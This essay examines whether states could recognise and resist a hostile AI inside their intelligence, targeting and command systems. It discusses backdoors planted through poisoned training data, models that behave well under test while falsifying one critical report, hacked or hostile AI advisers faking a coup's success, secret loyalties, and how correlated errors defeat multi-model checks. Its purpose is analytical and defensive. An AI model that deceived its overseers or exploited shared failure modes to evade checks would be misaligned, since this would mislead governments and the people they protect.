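# Could States Recognise and Resist a Hostile AI When Their Intelligence and Command Systems Run on AI?

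## How states sense, decide and command, and what could go wrong

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and emergency services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images, translate intercepted calls, draft reports and lay out options for the people in charge. An AI system can be hostile, meaning that it acts against the people it is meant to serve, because someone tampered with it or its training went wrong. The officials who would have to notice this may be reading reports that the same system helped to write. Could a state still recognise a hostile AI and resist it?

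States have soldiers, police officers, ships and prisons, and AI systems have almost nothing comparable. This advantage can protect a state only if someone notices the danger, someone with authority decides what to do, and the order arrives intact.

In September 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published *AI and Expertise*, an article on this dependence by Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name. Martin describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. The service recruits someone who can sit in on another government's deliberations because a president cannot, and it uses satellites to photograph enemy missile sites that a military planner cannot visit. Leaders have always had to trust reports they could not check themselves, but the service now delegates part of its own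 job to software.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from control theory. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Soldiers and tanks mostly fall under a separate requirement, "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A state can have plenty of that capacity and still lack a working loop. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough.

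### From sensor to order

An AI model is a program that learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. An agent is a model with tools and permission to take many steps by itself, such as searching a database and forwarding the results. A decision support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a commander or official. It may contain one model, several agents or no AI.

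Suppose a satellite passes over a garrison at night and photographs missile launchers on the road out. In the United States the picture goes to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which holds far more imagery than its staff could look at, so detection models scan it first. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says these tools find objects faster and direct analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time. For intercepted calls, the National Security Agency automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of communications, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. This first sorting determines what people see later, so if the model does not flag the launchers, quite possibly no person will ever open the picture.

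A flagged picture reaches an analyst, who compares it with other reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that the agency wants to build into its analysts' software. They would flag trends, help draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions) and compare drafts against the agency's professional standards (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). A tool that helps write a judgment can provide little independent check on it.

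Some assessments already go out without an analyst. NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that the agency was sending products made without human involvement to readers as senior as the president. Each carries a label reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a breakdown of what the machine did. The label is a sensible precaution, but software generates it too, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The CIA has also produced at least one AI-generated report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as free of human involvement, but Defense One's account of the same remarks is less clear about what people contributed.

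The assessment then goes to a commander with options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Agents combine intercepts, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for options that use only forces already on station. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm. Humans choose at every stage, but the system produced nearly every figure they weigh. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

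The US military is building something close to this. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options within seconds. The department adds that commanders stay in charge of every decision and that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true and Rosen and Anderson-Samways can still be right, because a commander may choose freely among the options presented but have no way of knowing about one the network left out.

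So, according to the department, a human still gives the order. But the place, weapon and timing come largely from the option the commander picked, and any error made at an earlier stage now reaches the unit with the commander's authority behind it. When the unit carries out the order, someone may be looking at the actual road for the first time since the satellite pass, though nobody will be if the weapon is a long-range missile.

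The last step is feedback. The unit reports back, another satellite photographs the site, and the results go into the software again. Maven Smart System, the Palantir package on which Agent Network builds, takes in readiness reports from friendly units, satellite intelligence and social media, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If the model that misread the first picture also analyses the second, the feedback will tend to confirm the mistake.

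Intelligence collection, analysis and dissemination used to happen in sequence, with a handover between steps. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes running all three at the same time, in a continuous exchange. This would be faster, but it would remove the handovers, when a person could stop and ask where a report had come from.

### Stopped, wrong or turned

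A single point of failure is a component whose failure disables the whole system because nothing else can do its job. If five offices handle the launcher report in turn and all use the same model, that model is a single point of failure, even though the organisation chart shows five separate offices.

An AI link can fail by stopping, which security engineers call a loss of availability. When the screen goes blank or the vendor's data centre goes down, everyone knows at once and can turn to whatever fallback they have kept, though the outage may still be disastrous in the middle of a battle. Vendors also have good reason to prevent outages, because outages drive customers away, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*.

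The link can also be wrong, which is a failure of reliability. For example, the model may mistake fuel trucks for launchers or work badly in snow. Such errors have no purpose behind them, so they occur in unimportant cases as well as important ones, and users who compare outputs with what actually happened will gradually learn where the system is weak. This works less well for a model that warns of surprise attack, because there are very few chances to check whether it is right.

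Someone can also turn the link against its users, which is a failure of integrity. The system still runs, its reports look normal, and most of them are true. Suppose a detection model handles 9,999 images in 10,000 correctly and misses only the one that shows the launchers. It would score 99.99 per cent on an accuracy test. A random fault would be unlikely to affect that particular image, but a hostile system could select it, and could behave perfectly whenever it seemed to be under test.

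Banerjee and Aarne apply the same distinction to deliberate attacks. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, which performance tests will usually reveal. Subversion leaves the model's abilities intact but adds hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular word or situation triggers it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data. When someone tampers with conventional software, security tools can look for the altered code, but poisoned training leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of quite different sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and planting a crude backdoor is far short of corrupting an intelligence agency's judgment. In the invented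 scenario that opens their study, the developer takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has been putting subtle flaws into American software.

This can happen without an enemy. A misaligned AI system is one whose goals or actions differ from what its developers and users intended, and training can produce one even when nobody means harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the examples of a targeting system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, and one that understates expected civilian deaths because its operators prefer to hear low estimates. They write that failures of this type have appeared in experiments with leading models, though their military examples are projections. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the word "integrity" for unauthorised changes, but they list misaligned AI agents among the actors who might make such changes. Whether a system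 was tampered with or became misaligned in training hardly matters to an official reading its output. In both cases, the report serves some end other than the official's own, and the official can't tell this from reading it.

### The worry as an argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect armed forces to grow dependent on AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", until removing it would endanger the state. This could happen without anyone seizing control. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, gave an example of the reasoning behind such decisions in the summer of 2026: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Given what rivals are doing, each decision may well be right. The worry is about their combined effect, which can be set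 out in steps.

1. A state can use force against a threat only if reports of the threat reach people with authority, and their orders reach the units.
2. AI systems stand at most steps along that route, and the people there are losing the ability to do the work without them.
3. An AI system in such a position could become hostile, through tampering or misalignment.
4. The people and safeguards around it could fail to notice in time, because its false reports look like its true ones and the safeguards draw on the same system or the same sources.
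5. Even if they noticed, they could fail to act, because they could not command without the system or could not establish who or what was behind the trouble.
6. So a state could keep almost all of its coercive power, its ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it, and still fail to recognise or resist a hostile AI.

If the first three steps hold, either step 4 or step 5 completes the argument. Step 3 has some direct support. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned agents have already attempted to hack government websites and private companies. But people caught these attempts, which were much cruder than quietly falsifying reports. A hostile model inside the chain would have an easier start because it would already have authorised access, as a human insider does.

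### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept step 1 and still think the later steps are exaggerated. Soldiers can see for themselves, and a general who doubts a report of launchers on the road can telephone the border post. The US intelligence community has 18 member organisations with their own sources and often their own opinions, and a hostile AI would have to keep its deception consistent across all of them for as long as it mattered. The agencies are also aware of the risk. Whitworth, while praising machine-generated intelligence, named warning and targeting as areas where a human may need to double-check the model. Separation between networks also helps. When hackers got into an unclassified CIA system in November 2026, the disruption did not affect classified systems, according to a source quoted in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

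The sceptic can even argue that AI makes a state harder to fool. Without it, an agency would realistically have too few people for its data. *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), a study from CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in London, warns in its foreword that analysts without AI risk "drowning in data" and missing new dangers. NGA says its models are improving to the point of matching or beating human detection. A hostile AI would leave signs in network logs and money transfers, and other AI systems may be the only ones fast enough to find them.

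Sensible delegation does not require perfect trust either. People let financial advisers manage their savings despite a conflict of interest over fees, because the advisers' competence outweighs it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) formalises this idea. In its account, delegating every kind of decision to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating a limited class of decisions can be worthwhile even when the AI's values are noticeably off. By that standard, using a model to sort satellite pictures may be justified, but delegation is harder to justify when the model also writes the assessment and ranks the options.

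Much of the disagreement is about whether the safeguards are really separate. Suppose two checks each miss a false report one time in ten. If they are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same corrupted model, both miss it one time in ten, so the second check adds nothing. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. The telephone call to the border post is a separate check as long as the post is not reading from the same screen. Two agencies that use the same vendor's model may not be separate checks. Ellis said the CIA wants several vendors so that no single company can constrain its work. Using several vendors should also reduce the risk of a common-cause failure, but would not remove it, because poisoned text on public websites can end up in several developers' training data.

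The sceptic's argument is strongest for threats like the launchers, which anyone standing beside the road can see. A hostile AI could move through government networks without passing anyone who could see it, and the people looking for it would depend on software for nearly everything they knew.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No state has yet had to recognise or resist a hostile AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* calls loss of control a "hypothetical state" and proposes watching for it with the warning methods that intelligence agencies use against foreign attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that experts disagree about how likely and how severe it would be. Much of the writing on the subject consists of threat models, which are reasoned accounts of how control might be lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of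 Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) surveys several, including one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argues that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

The steps of the argument are easier to test one at a time. Evidence on the first comes from political theory and history, and on the second from observation of deployed systems. Evidence on the fourth comes from official inquiries into intelligence failures, espionage cases, incident reports on forged messages and failed dispatch systems, and controlled experiments in which people or auditors try to catch a misleading AI. Evidence on the fifth comes from exercises without digital systems and forensic investigations of past attacks. The inquiries and espionage cases had real stakes, but the deceivers were human. The experiments use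 real AI, but participants usually have little at stake. Nearly all of this evidence concerns deceptions that somebody eventually uncovered, which probably makes detection look easier than it is.

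## Why a state's force depends on information it can trust

A state can use its force only if reports and orders get through. This idea is much older than AI, and the case for it is mostly theoretical. The sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines the state as a community that successfully "claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a territory. This monopoly requires an obedient staff and the material means of violence, and Weber observed that in a modern state the staff do not own those means. A colonel, for example, does not own the tanks. The ruler's force therefore depends on people using state property as directed because they accept the direction. Weber also thought a civil servant's honour lay in carrying out an order conscientiously even after objecting to it, because otherwise "the whole apparatus would fall to pieces". He may well have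 been right, but the same discipline also helps anyone who can produce an order that looks genuine.

Nearly two centuries earlier, the philosopher David Hume had wondered in *Of the First Principles of Government* at how easily the few govern the many. Since the many are always stronger, he concluded that rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. Even tyrants depend on it. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume mostly meant opinions about who has a right to rule and whether the government does any good, but he also mentioned "the presumed opinion of others" in passing. A guardsman who despises the emperor may still obey because he presumes that the other guards will.

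### What rulers can see and what people tell them

Legibility is how far a state can see and record the people, places and events it governs. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott called the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew very little about its subjects' wealth, harvests, whereabouts or even identities. As a result, its interventions were often crude and defeated their own purpose. Governments slowly learned more by introducing standard measures, land registers and official languages. Scott compares the results to abridged maps, which leave out whatever officials had no use for. An official who works only from such a map will not notice what is missing.

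The officials who manage a state's information may have their own interests. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Brad DeLong replies to Scott with the example of Emperor Justinian, who worried that great landlords were turning his soldiers into private thugs. One of those landlords, Flavius Apion, also headed Justinian's bureaucracy.

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone. Infrastructural power is the capacity to get decisions carried out across the whole territory. Mann's example of pure despotic power is the Red Queen, who can have people beheaded on command, but only if they are within reach. Feudal kings had little of either power and governed through magnates, clerics and towns. A modern democracy has little despotic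 power, but it can tax wages at source, retrieve records about anyone and enforce its will almost anywhere within the day. Mann lists literacy and fast communication among the techniques that made this possible. A state that governs through records and messages therefore has more to lose when they become unreliable than a king who governed through barons.

Fear makes a state's records less reliable. The economist Ronald Wintrobe, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), described a "dictator's dilemma": a ruler who frightens people gets praise from everyone, loyal or not, and so cannot tell who is loyal. More repression brings more obedience but leaves the ruler with less information. A ruler who turns to software may not escape the dilemma, because training can have a similar effect without fear. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, a targeting system understates civilian deaths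 because its operators like low numbers.

During the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese state acted with full force on false reports. In 1958 local officials, eager to please and afraid of being labelled "rightist", reported miraculous harvests, and Beijing announced a grain crop of 375 million tonnes, nearly double the previous year's. Official statistics later put the 1958 crop at about 200 million tonnes. The state based its grain collections on the inflated reports. When villages could not deliver, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding grain and sent teams to search for it, often with beatings. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in the summer of 1959 and Mao dismissed him, after which few people were willing to repeat the criticism. The 1959 harvest was smaller than the 1958 harvest, but the state collected more grain. Estimates of deaths in the famine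 range from roughly 15 million to 45 million.

China's government had lost none of its coercive power. The false numbers were so deadly because the collection teams went where the government sent them.

### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

The study of coups offers a modern version of Hume's remark about presumed opinion. For *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh assembled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the idea that they are battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins.

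Suppose a colonel has to choose a side and would rather the government survived. The numbers here are invented, but the ordering is plausible.

| The colonel's choice | Coup wins | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the coup | 6 | −10 |
| Stays loyal | −10 | 10 |

Let p be the colonel's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. Joining is worth 6p − 10(1 − p), or 16p − 10, to her. Staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. Joining is the better choice once p passes 20/36, about 56 per cent. A colonel with no preference between the sides, who valued being on the winning side at 10 whichever side won, would switch at 50 per cent. This colonel's dislike of the plotters therefore raises the threshold by only about six percentage points.

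But p depends on what the other colonels do, and they are all making the same calculation, so their beliefs about p can be self-fulfilling. Take ten colonels with identical preferences. If each gives the coup a 30 per cent chance, loyalty is worth 4 and joining −5.2, so all ten stay loyal and the coup collapses. If each gives it 80 per cent, joining is worth 2.8 and loyalty −6, so all ten join a coup that none of them wanted. A colonel can also sit it out, for example by claiming to be ill. If that is worth 2 whatever happens, it is the best choice when p is between 40 and 75 per cent.

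A public broadcast can therefore do more than a private letter, which changes what one colonel thinks of the coup's chances. If she hears a broadcast, she also knows that the other nine heard it. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) reports Singh's conclusion that plotters should seize the main station and use their airtime to insist that they have already won, even if they haven't, without trying to justify themselves. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with the side they chose.

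### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners calling themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern, while holding him under house arrest. Their leaders included the defence minister and the chairman of the KGB, the security service. According to a speaker in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of the First Extraordinary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1991), there were more than 500 tanks and nearly ten divisions in Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, opposed the group from the parliament building with the support of a crowd.

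The committee understood that broadcasting mattered. *Televorot* (Bonnell and Freidin, 1993) describes paratroopers surrounding the television centre at dawn and a decree that left only nine newspapers in print. But that evening *Vremya*, the main news programme, showed film of Yeltsin standing on a tank. It typically drew 150 million viewers a night at the time, more than 80 per cent of Soviet adults. Two independent radio stations also stayed on the air. Yeltsin's side printed 38,000 copies of his appeal, and more than a hundred legislators split into groups to talk to soldiers, according to a dispatch from the time reprinted in *AP Was There* (WTOP, 2021).

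In terms of the payoff table, the tanks should have raised p well above 56 per cent, but the film on *Vremya* lowered it for everyone at once. Many powerful people waited. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* describes figures who stayed noncommittal or out of sight, including a foreign minister with a vague illness. In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, the plotters were much the stronger side, but Yeltsin's people spread a partly untrue story that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to believe that their troops would not obey and cancelled the assault on parliament. A news anchor writing in The Moscow Times (2018) recalled that once the elite saw on official television that the coup was crumbling, their loyalty "swung dramatically toward Yeltsin".

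Yeltsin may also have had better information than the plotters, who had the tanks. Cockburn (1994), in *US agents helped Yeltsin break coup*, relays the journalist Seymour Hersh's report that American codebreakers were reading the plotters' most secure communications and that President Bush had the results passed to Yeltsin. By Hersh's account, this told Yeltsin which commanders backed the coup. The story depends heavily on an unnamed official.

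The National Security Agency's history *Night of the Living Coup* instead attributes the failure to several commanders who refused the order to storm the parliament because they were unwilling to fire on their fellow citizens. Both probably happened. But a false report can easily change what soldiers expect other units to do, while it can't easily overcome their reluctance to shoot the people in front of them.

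Orbach has wider doubts, because seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and the dataset leaves out the years before 1950, when beliefs about who had the right to rule sometimes decided whether a coup succeeded. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers held much of the city centre, and some undecided generals were leaning towards supporting them until the emperor ordered the army to crush them. In Germany in July 1944, the Valkyrie plotters' assurances stopped persuading officers once they learned that Hitler was alive. Holding one channel also no longer convinces everybody, because so many others are available. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters did what Singh would have advised, seizing a major television station and announcing victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

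### Two arguments about replacing people

In all these cases the force belonged to people who could refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end that. As it concerns states, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. States serve their people tolerably well partly because they need them, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. That need gives people a hold over the state. Soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.
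3. AI could do the work instead. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace much of the police and army.
4. Competition with other states and the promise of cheaper, more obedient administration push governments to make the change.
5. Elections may continue, but a state that no longer needs its citizens has much less reason to heed them.

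This could happen without anyone being hostile or even deceived. The best evidence is an analogy with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to citizens they hardly tax. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a state's need for its citizens is only part of the explanation. Oil states also still employ human guards, so they do not test the third step. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the influence people have because they are needed is hard to appreciate, since nobody has ever seen it absent.

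Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, apply the argument to armed forces, where keeping a slower human in a job may come to look irresponsible. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 broke procedure and correctly dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. They ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow for disobedience like his. If that would be too risky, they argue, it is questionable whether anyone should build such systems.

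The other argument does need a villain. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that even dictators rely on other people:

1. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out and other soldiers to stay out of the way. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those soldiers, and of the officials a new ruler would need afterwards.
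3. The AI systems could obey one person. A head of state might openly insist on it, a developer might build in a secret loyalty (a concealed disposition to serve one party's interests), or someone might hack them.
4. The force need not be large. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.
5. A tiny group, or one person, could therefore take over a state without persuading any soldiers at all.

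The second step needs AI far more capable than what existed when Davidson and his co-authors published in April 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since, but most of the military routes they describe also require armed forces to have replaced soldiers with autonomous machines on a large scale, which takes factories and budgets as well as software. The third step depends on tests for secret loyalties falling behind the methods for hiding them, which Davidson and his co-authors consider a real possibility but not a certainty.

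### A hostile AI with no forces of its own

Both arguments are about taking people out of the state. A third claim concerns people who are still in it:

1. A state's forces are human and willing to obey legitimate orders.
2. They act on what they believe about the facts and about what other units will do.
3. AI systems supply much of that information.
4. The people who receive it cannot check it elsewhere in time.
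5. So a hostile AI without a single soldier could send the state's forces to the wrong place, keep them in barracks or turn them against each other.

Human refusal, the safeguard in the other two arguments, helps much less here. A soldier can refuse an order she thinks is wicked, but she has no reason to refuse one that is reasonable given the information she has, even if that information is false.

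A hypothetical scenario from Forethought comes close to this claim. Most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. In the payoff table, every colonel's p rises to 80 per cent, and each knows that most of the others consult the same adviser. The adviser serves the same purpose as the captured radio station, but the plotters don't need to send paratroopers to surround a building. The plotters in the scenario are human, but a hostile adviser could send the same message without being hacked.

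Soldiers can check some of what they are told against what they see. The commanders outside the Russian parliament knew that the people behind the barricades were their fellow citizens, and no briefing could have hidden that from them. A hostile AI that needed human troops to do something monstrous in plain view would face the same difficulty. But direct observation corrects only what a unit does on the spot, unless the news reaches the centre by a route that the deceiver does not control. Chinese villagers in 1959 could see that their granaries were empty, yet the grain collections continued. A colonel also cannot learn by looking what other commanders will do, and a unit that never receives an order to move sees only its own barracks.

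Some premodern states lasted for centuries despite having poor information, which defeats any strong version of the claim that force depends on good information. A Roman governor did not need an accurate land register to burn down a rebellious town. But those states attempted less from the centre, and other people did much of the governing with their own means. This arrangement had drawbacks, such as Justinian's trouble with Apion, and a modern state that wanted to return to it would first have to find local powers able to govern in this way. Ignorance is also different from deception. A ruler who has no information at least knows to send someone to look, whereas Mao had detailed information that was false.

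Governments can also delegate authority in advance. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. Standing orders like these work well when communications fail, because they need no live connection. They protect less well against deception, because every standing order contains a condition, and someone has to judge from incoming signals whether it holds. The more freely units may act alone, the more damage one false signal can do before anyone corrects it.

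The premise that people act on beliefs about facts and about each other still holds, at least until machines replace the people. The premise that they cannot check those beliefs in time holds only in some situations. It fails where the truth is easy to see or where information arrives by several routes, as it did in Moscow and in Turkey. A hostile AI would need to control most of the routes, or one that people trusted over all the others, so buying AI from several suppliers should make this harder.

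The first step of the original argument is therefore too broad. Soldiers who can see a threat for themselves and already have the authority to act can fight it even if all their computer systems are down. But the state's forces can't act against an intruder inside government networks until they receive a report of it. If that report is false, their response depends heavily on whether a true one can reach them by another route.

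## When second channels and rival agencies catch false information

Another route helps only if whatever corrupted the first has not reached it too. Reactor engineers have worked on this problem for half a century, because a nuclear plant relies on backup pumps and generators that must not all fail on the same day. The simplest version of their arithmetic, the beta-factor model, is

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

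Here n is the number of channels, and p is the chance that any one of them fails by passing a false report as true. β (beta) is the share of those failures that come from a cause common to every channel. P(all fail) is the chance that the false report gets past all of them. The first term covers shared failures and does not shrink as n grows, because a shared cause defeats every channel at once. The second term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and it shrinks very fast as n grows.

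Suppose three channels report on the missile launchers from the earlier example: a satellite picture, an intercepted call and a border post. Each would pass a false report with probability 0.05. If they fail independently, all three pass it with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. If half of their failures share a cause, the probability is 0.025 + 0.025³, or about 0.025, some 200 times higher.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | False reports per million that pass three channels | That pass ten channels |
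|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 1% | 621 | 500 |
| 10% | 5,091 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 25,016 | 25,000 |

Even if only 1 per cent of a channel's failures affect every channel at once (a β of 1 per cent), three channels are five times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent, and adding seven more barely helps. A government with three channels should probably look for what they share before it pays for a fourth.

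That search is harder than it sounds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model, which allows for causes that disable some backups and spare others. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that plant owners often respond to a breakdown by running the backup successfully, or by pointing out that it contains different parts. The NRC does not accept a successful run as proof that the backup is free of the same problem, because the cause may lie in how the plant organises its maintenance. In one of its examples, an emergency diesel generator failed because of paint, so it would be useful to know where else the painters had worked. Like the owner who points to different parts, two agencies that buy their AI models from different vendors have not yet shown that the models would fail separately.

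Reactor engineers can also estimate β from decades of breakdown records, but nobody has such records for deliberate deception. An attacker would also look for whatever the channels share.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Any plan to have one company's model check another's assumes that the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 language models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one time in three expected by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

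In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer that catches people as well, but that explanation doesn't help an official who doesn't know the right answer.

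Newer models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different firms, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of judges:

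n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so they were worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. By the same formula, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independence would have predicted 99.99. "Right" here meant agreeing with most of 100 human annotators, often about ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

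Averages can also hide cases where every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Seventeen is a small number, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. Still, no vote among these models could have recovered the listed answers to those problems.

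Forecasting is the closest of these tests to intelligence work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Copies of one model do worse than a mixture of models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

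The size of the effect is uncertain. Spiro's Claude and Gemini models had an error correlation of 0.74, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 for a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while eight other models in the same test were nearly interchangeable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) suggests one reason to treat all such figures with caution, which is that the estimate depends on which models are compared. If the models are all alike, their shared mistakes look like the result of hard questions.

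All these studies measure unintentional mistakes. A second vendor's model might do better against tampering than the correlations imply, because it is unlikely to share a backdoor planted in the first unless the same poisoned text reached both. It will probably do worse against misalignment caused by training methods the vendors share. Comparing answers may not reveal that misalignment, because shared errors that are consistent with each other produce no contradiction, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

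Adding weaker models to a panel of AI judges is an inexpensive way to make it more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, openly available models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The three models from different firms still voted more accurately by themselves on that test, and a weak model might well miss a deception that a strong one had carefully constructed. But a somewhat worse check that fails on different occasions from the others can be worth more than a better one that fails at the same time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to research on AI safety techniques. The same reasoning favours the sentry at the border post, who did not learn what a missile launcher looks like from the public internet.

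### The case for duplicate agencies

In a 1969 article on redundancy and overlap in government, the political scientist Martin Landau used reliability theory to argue against reformers, who had long regarded two agencies doing one job as waste. He reasoned that any office will sometimes fail, and that without overlap one failure can bring down the whole system. If several offices do the same work independently, the system fails only when all of them do. As offices are added, the chance of that falls exponentially, while the cost rises only in proportion to their number. Landau thought the American constitution worked this way, with its two chambers, separate branches and many states.

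Jonathan Bendor applied the idea to public transport in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of several American urban regions. He found that rivals react to each other, which the arithmetic leaves out. In Minneapolis–St Paul, two bodies with overlapping planning powers disagreed about rail and buses, and each had to defend assumptions that a monopoly could have left unexamined. Unlike a backup pump, which waits for the main pump to fail, a rival agency looks for errors, but only if it gains something by finding them and can get at the evidence. Rivals can also agree to leave each other alone.

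The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known reply in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), about the extra guards American nuclear plants hired after the attacks of September 2001. He described three ways more guards could reduce security: a new guard may let attackers in, each guard may relax because others are watching, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Sagan had already argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that backups can hide faults, because the system keeps running and nobody investigates.

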